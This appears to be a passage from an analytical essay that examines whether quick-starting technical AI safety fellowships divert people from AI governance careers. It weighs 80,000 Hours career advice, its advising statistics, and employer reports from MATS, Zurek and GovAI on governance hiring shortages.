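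People who reply late can differ from people who reply promptly. In an earlier study of its alumni, MATS found three who had completed the programme and were working on making AI more capable. Two of them replied too late to be counted in its charts and statistics, though MATS still listed them.

The remaining problem is that people may misremember why they chose their work, which could bias the results in either direction. A researcher who enjoys interpretability will tend to remember always having wanted to do it, even if they chose it because a policy fellowship was slow to reply. One who regrets the choice may blame the slow reply for a decision they made because of salary.

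Asking people before they choose avoids this problem, and the EA Survey team can already follow up some respondents. To check whether left-wing respondents had been leaving the movement, it matched more than 570 people who had given their politics in both 2022 and 2024. About 20% of respondents in 2022 were still deding on a career strategy, so if the matched group was typical, it includes roughly 110 people who were undecided in 2022 and may have chosen since. Only some of them will have been considering AI. 80,000 Hours could reach far more people, since 9,444 applied for its career advice in 2024. Adding two questions to its application form, about applicants' first and second choices of work, would record what they wanted before any programme had accepted them.

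## What career advisers and employers report

Career advisers talk to people who haven't yet chosen between technical research and governance, so they might notice diversion that surveys and alumni records miss. They publish advice on how long each path takes to enter and how much feedback it gives, but say little about people choosing technical research because they could start sooner. The clearest published impression of which way people were moving came from 80,000 Hours in 2024, and it was that technical people were choosing governance.

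### How advisers compare the two paths

According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, jobs in technical AI safety research are very hard to get, partly because there are too few managers, and newcomers may need several years to build their skills. But exceptionally talented people from other quantitative fields have sometimes moved into it in less than a year, and strong software engineers could apply for some jobs right away, even without a background in machine learning.

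Technical research is therefore quicker to enter for some people than for others. A good software engineer has reason to expect an earlier start there than at a think tank, but a biology graduate who has never programmed has no obvious reason to. If faster entry draws anyone away from governance work, it should mostly be people who can already write good software.

Advice about government careers includes warnings that they progress slowly, but also reasons to start early. 80,000 Hours argues that even fairly junior staff can have a big influence, because politicians often defer to experts on their staff. It adds that chances to change policy can open and close quickly, so it helps to be in government already when one appears. If that is right, someone who expects advanced AI within a few years has a reason to enter government now, and the objection that they would have no time to gain influence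 is weaker.

The same guide describes some quicker routes into governance work. State governments move much faster than the federal government, and their jobs are less competitive. People who work on a winning election campaign can sometimes follow the candidate into a congressional office. BlueDot Impact's course on governing advanced AI takes six days full-time, but people who finish it still need to find a job.

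Technical research has clearer tests of ability than governance work. 80,000 Hours reports that Google DeepMind's safety team would probably want to interview anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic would immediately interview anyone who could fix a very serious bug in a major machine-learning library with a few weeks' work. Newcomers can try either task at home and will know whether they succeeded.

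People considering government get vaguer advice. 80,000 Hours says it isn't unusual to have 20 to 30 informal chats while working out which role might suit you. Those chats could easily take less time than the 300 hours for reproducing a paper, which is more than seven weeks of full-time work. But the technical test gives a clear answer, which matters most to people who don't trust their own judgement about whether they fit in.

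The effect of policy work is much harder to judge, as 80,000 Hours' account of the American opioid epidemic illustrates. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, but deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because the laws dealt mainly with prescriptions while the increase came from illegally made fentanyl. A staffer who worked on the 2016 law could have waited six years and still not known how many people would have died without it.

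Technical research may have gained its advantage in feedback only recently. Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, introduces an interview with Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic by saying that AI safety work was long "frustrating and low feedback", and usually meant theorising about alignment or trying to persuade people to care. Karnofsky thinks this has completely reversed, and that there is now plenty of concrete work for people of almost any background. Some caution is warranted because Anthropic recruits technical researchers, but the history is plausible. If he is right, few people can have chosen technical research for its feedback before the change, and those who have done so since are still early in their careers.

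Some policy advisers suggest that newcomers look for early feedback within governance. *The US AI policy landscape* recommends choosing first jobs where people can practise writing, research and management and learn how well they are doing, then using that experience to get posts with more direct influence. A newcomer who followed this advice would spend their first year or two working under a good supervisor and focus on impact later. Their early work would then differ much less from a technical fellowship, where people also mostly learn.

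Other advisers mainly serve people who are less at risk of being drawn away from governance work. Successif, Probably Good and High Impact Professionals help bring experienced people, rather than new graduates, into AI safety, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. Horizon, which places people in policy jobs, steers people towards policy. Its free careers website, Emerging Tech Policy, has guides to Congress, federal agencies, networking and security clearances.

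People who want to enter policy also now have plenty of visible guidance. 80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in AI policy?* lists 57 courses, articles, organisations and fellowships that the group's advisers often recommend. This is some evidence against the view that newcomers choose research because nobody shows them another way in, though a list of 57 things to read or apply for is less inviting than one fellowship with a deadline and a stipend.

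### How the advice has changed since 2023

After ChatGPT drew attention to AI policy, 80,000 Hours encouraged readers to consider governance but was unsure what they should do there. Its *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* described a lot of uncertainty about which strategies would be best, although parts of the field seemed to be converging on some ideas.

By August 2024, 80,000 Hours had moved AI governance to the top of its list of career paths and put technical research second. In *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024), it wrote that when it first recommended governance, there were very few jobs on the most important problems, and most of the work was researching undeveloped ideas. It said there were now many more jobs, and governments seemed more willing to act.

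80,000 Hours gave nine reasons for the change, including that governance was still the less developed field and that AI companies were lobbying against safety rules. Another was that even if researchers found a way to make AI systems safe, somebody would have to make sure companies used it. None of the nine was about how soon a newcomer could start or get feedback. 80,000 Hours also stressed that technical research would still be the best option for many people who suited it.

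By August 2024, 80,000 Hours, one of the field's best-known career advisers, ranked governance above technical research, so anyone who chose technical research for its speed was going against that ranking. Before then, 80,000 Hours ranked technical research first, and its advice may have helped draw people away from governance work.

The new ranking may also help explain why applications to Horizon grew much faster than applications to MATS in 2025. 80,000 Hours had more than 560,000 newsletter subscribers by the end of 2024. If even a few hundred of them acted on the new ranking, applications to policy programmes could have risen sharply without any change in how quickly those programmes started. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but Horizon could ask its applicants what first interested them in policy.

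In early 2025, 80,000 Hours changed direction again and focused mainly on helping people work on advanced AI, because it believed AI might soon advance a lot. It had already restarted its headhunting service in 2023, partly because it had come to prefer programmes that have an impact sooner. People who get their view of AI from 80,000 Hours may reason about their own careers in the same way. If so, they would care more about an eight-month delay than they did in 2022, even if 80,000 Hours was recommending governance.

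### What advisers count and what they remember

80,000 Hours publishes yearly totals for its advising service.

| Year | Applications for advice | Calls | Calls per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 14 |

Applications rose tenfold in four years, while calls rose less than fivefold. These totals include people interested in any of the world's problems, so they don't show how many were choosing between technical research and governance. Advisers also speak to only a selected group of applicants. In 2024 the team held one call for every seven applications. It has since raised its bar for accepting applicants, which cut calls by about 20%, and has begun to approach talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon. An undergraduate who takes the first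 fellowship they are offered may never speak to an adviser.

80,000 Hours based its 2024 comment about technical people on what its staff had seen. It knew of "many people with technical talent and track records" who were choosing governance because they thought they could make a bigger difference there, but it gave no number. Even if there were 50 such people, they would be less than 4% of that year's calls.

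The comment is still some evidence against the strongest form of the claim, since at least some people who could do technical research were choosing governance despite its slower start. It is much weaker evidence of how many people went the other way. An adviser is more likely to remember an accomplished engineer who gives up research for policy than to notice a computer science student who considers policy for a week and then joins a technical fellowship.

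80,000 Hours also has a stake in being right. It used the moves it had noticed as a reason to rank governance first, but some of those people may have moved because of its earlier advice. Moves made for that reason are not independent evidence that the advice was right.

80,000 Hours' placement records are firmer evidence that people found jobs, but they don't separate the two fields cleanly either. For its *Half-year update*, it surveyed 91 organisations and learned of about 181 new placements from its job board. The published breakdown puts both the Horizon Fellowship and MATS in an "other" category, so someone heading for a Senate office and someone heading for an interpretability project can be counted together, although the category would be easy to split.

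### Which people governance employers want

Governance employers have published very little about whom they struggle to hire, and their reported needs have changed. In 2023 Sam Clarke reported that think tanks, nonprofits and AI companies wanted researchers who could develop a valuable research agenda, and that some company teams also wanted people to help carry out policies. Zurek considers Clarke's account the most comprehensive public one of governance hiring, but warns that the situation may have changed a lot since.

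Zurek also cites a 2024 survey from the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for leaders in effective altruism. Respondents expected leadership and strategy to be the most valuable skills to recruit for. But they were answering about effective altruism as a whole, so the result may not apply to AI safety, let alone to governance.

Based on interviews that John Teichman conducted for it in late 2025, MATS Research reported that many technically strong candidates lacked government experience and didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials make policy. Employers thought people could learn much of this only by working in government, and recommended placing fellows in congressional offices or agencies instead of having them write policy papers on their own.

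For 2026, Zurek reports a strong need for people who understand both the technology and policy, and for experienced political operators. This finding comes from unpublished data, so nobody else can check how many employers supplied it or what they were asked. Zurek is less certain about governance than about any other area in the review.

GovAI lists operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and policy engagement professionals among the most in-demand roles in AI governance. The list appears on a recruitment page for its applied track, so GovAI has a reason to tell applicants that employers want them. But it was also recruiting researchers for the same winter, so it didn't need to exaggerate demand for other roles to fill its places.

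A related complaint is that AI governance has too few people who lobby. One count of British organisations found 32 full-time research posts at GovAI, 20 at Apollo Research and 12 at the Center for Long-Term Risk. Its author knew of no similarly large group of advocates in Britain lobbying the US government. The author classified people by quick judgements from websites and LinkedIn. Many people would call Apollo's staff technical researchers, because Apollo tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and counting them that way would cut the governance research total from 64 to 44.

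These reports are less independent of one another than they seem. Zurek says that every part of the review except the section on grantmaking relies heavily on material from MATS and Ryan Kidd. Kidd also commented on a draft of the review and gave guidance on Teichman's report. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funds MATS and was the largest funder of 80,000 Hours in 2024. Zurek thinks it provides well over half of philanthropic funding for AI safety. These ties don't make the reports wrong, but if MATS and Zurek both find a need for people who understand policy, their agreement is stronger evidence than one report alone and weaker evidence than two independent reports.

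MATS also has an interest in promoting fellowships. In its report, it describes them as crucial for hiring and invites donations to its next programme. But it also includes findings that are awkward for MATS, such as employers' complaint that three months is often too short to tell whether a researcher can work independently.

### Whether diversion could cause these shortages

Graduates who choose technical research this year can't have caused a shortage of experienced political operators. Those who chose it in earlier years could explain only a small part of the shortage, because so few people did technical research. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people worldwide were doing technical work on existential risks from AI in 2022. If a tenth of them (an invented share) would otherwise have gone into governance, governance lost about 30 people who would now have at least four years' experience.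 Governance employers would be glad to have those 30, but far more people already have political experience and have never worked on AI.

Employers could hire from that larger group, but it isn't clear that they try very hard. A public health specialist with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, wrote that several people in AI safety had told her that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound to be a good fit. If that attitude is common, employers are partly creating their own shortage of government experience. The shortage would also be surprising after the federal layoffs of 2025, which left more former government employees available to hire.

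Posts also stay empty because employers are cautious. In 25 interviews about hiring across AI safety, candidates described organisations that would rather leave a job unfilled than risk choosing the wrong person. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. One organisation got 670 applications for a single post. Long vacancies in governance or technical research are therefore poor evidence that suitable people have gone elsewhere.

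Diversion is a more plausible cause of the shortage of people with both technical and policy skills. If an engineer joins an interpretability team instead of spending two years learning how export controls work, there is one fewer person with both. The loss would show up within a few years, and engineers save the most time by entering technical research rather than governance.

However, the governance employers in Teichman's interviews described many technically strong candidates who don't understand government. That doesn't fit well with the idea that technical research is taking nearly all the engineers, since employers would then mostly meet policy people who don't understand AI. At least some technical people are applying, and they lack experience that few fellowships provide. Only a few of Teichman's interviews were about governance, and MATS may well have approached employers who see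 more technical applicants than most. Still, if the pattern is general, placing technical people in government offices would do more good than moving up the start date of another research fellowship.

Technical research may even help produce people with both technical and governance skills, if those who start in research later move into governance. The fellowship records contain few such moves.

Diversion has little effect on most of the other jobs employers want to fill. Zurek's list of governance skills, drawn from five posts, includes writing memos, judging political timing and getting on with people from opposing parties. Interpretability researchers have no particular advantage in any of these, so most would not have become the communications director that a governance organisation needs. Operations jobs are hard to fill throughout AI safety. Zurek heard that many attract hundreds of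 applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations.

Research managers are an exception, because technical organisations also want them and find them particularly hard to hire. A governance organisation could easily lose a good manager to a technical one, but the manager would probably be choosing between two jobs with different salaries and colleagues, and would have little reason to care which field has faster fellowships.

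If technical research does draw newcomers away from governance, technical organisations may not need many of them. Teichman found that these organisations had so few senior people to supervise juniors that they mostly hired people who needed little supervision. They also expected AI to reduce the demand for junior technical staff within two to five years. MATS hasn't formally checked how well its 2024 report on hiring held up, so this forecast deserves some doubt. If it is right, many people who chose technical research because they could start early will soon be looking for other work. Governance employers could hire them, but would still have to teach them the legislative process.
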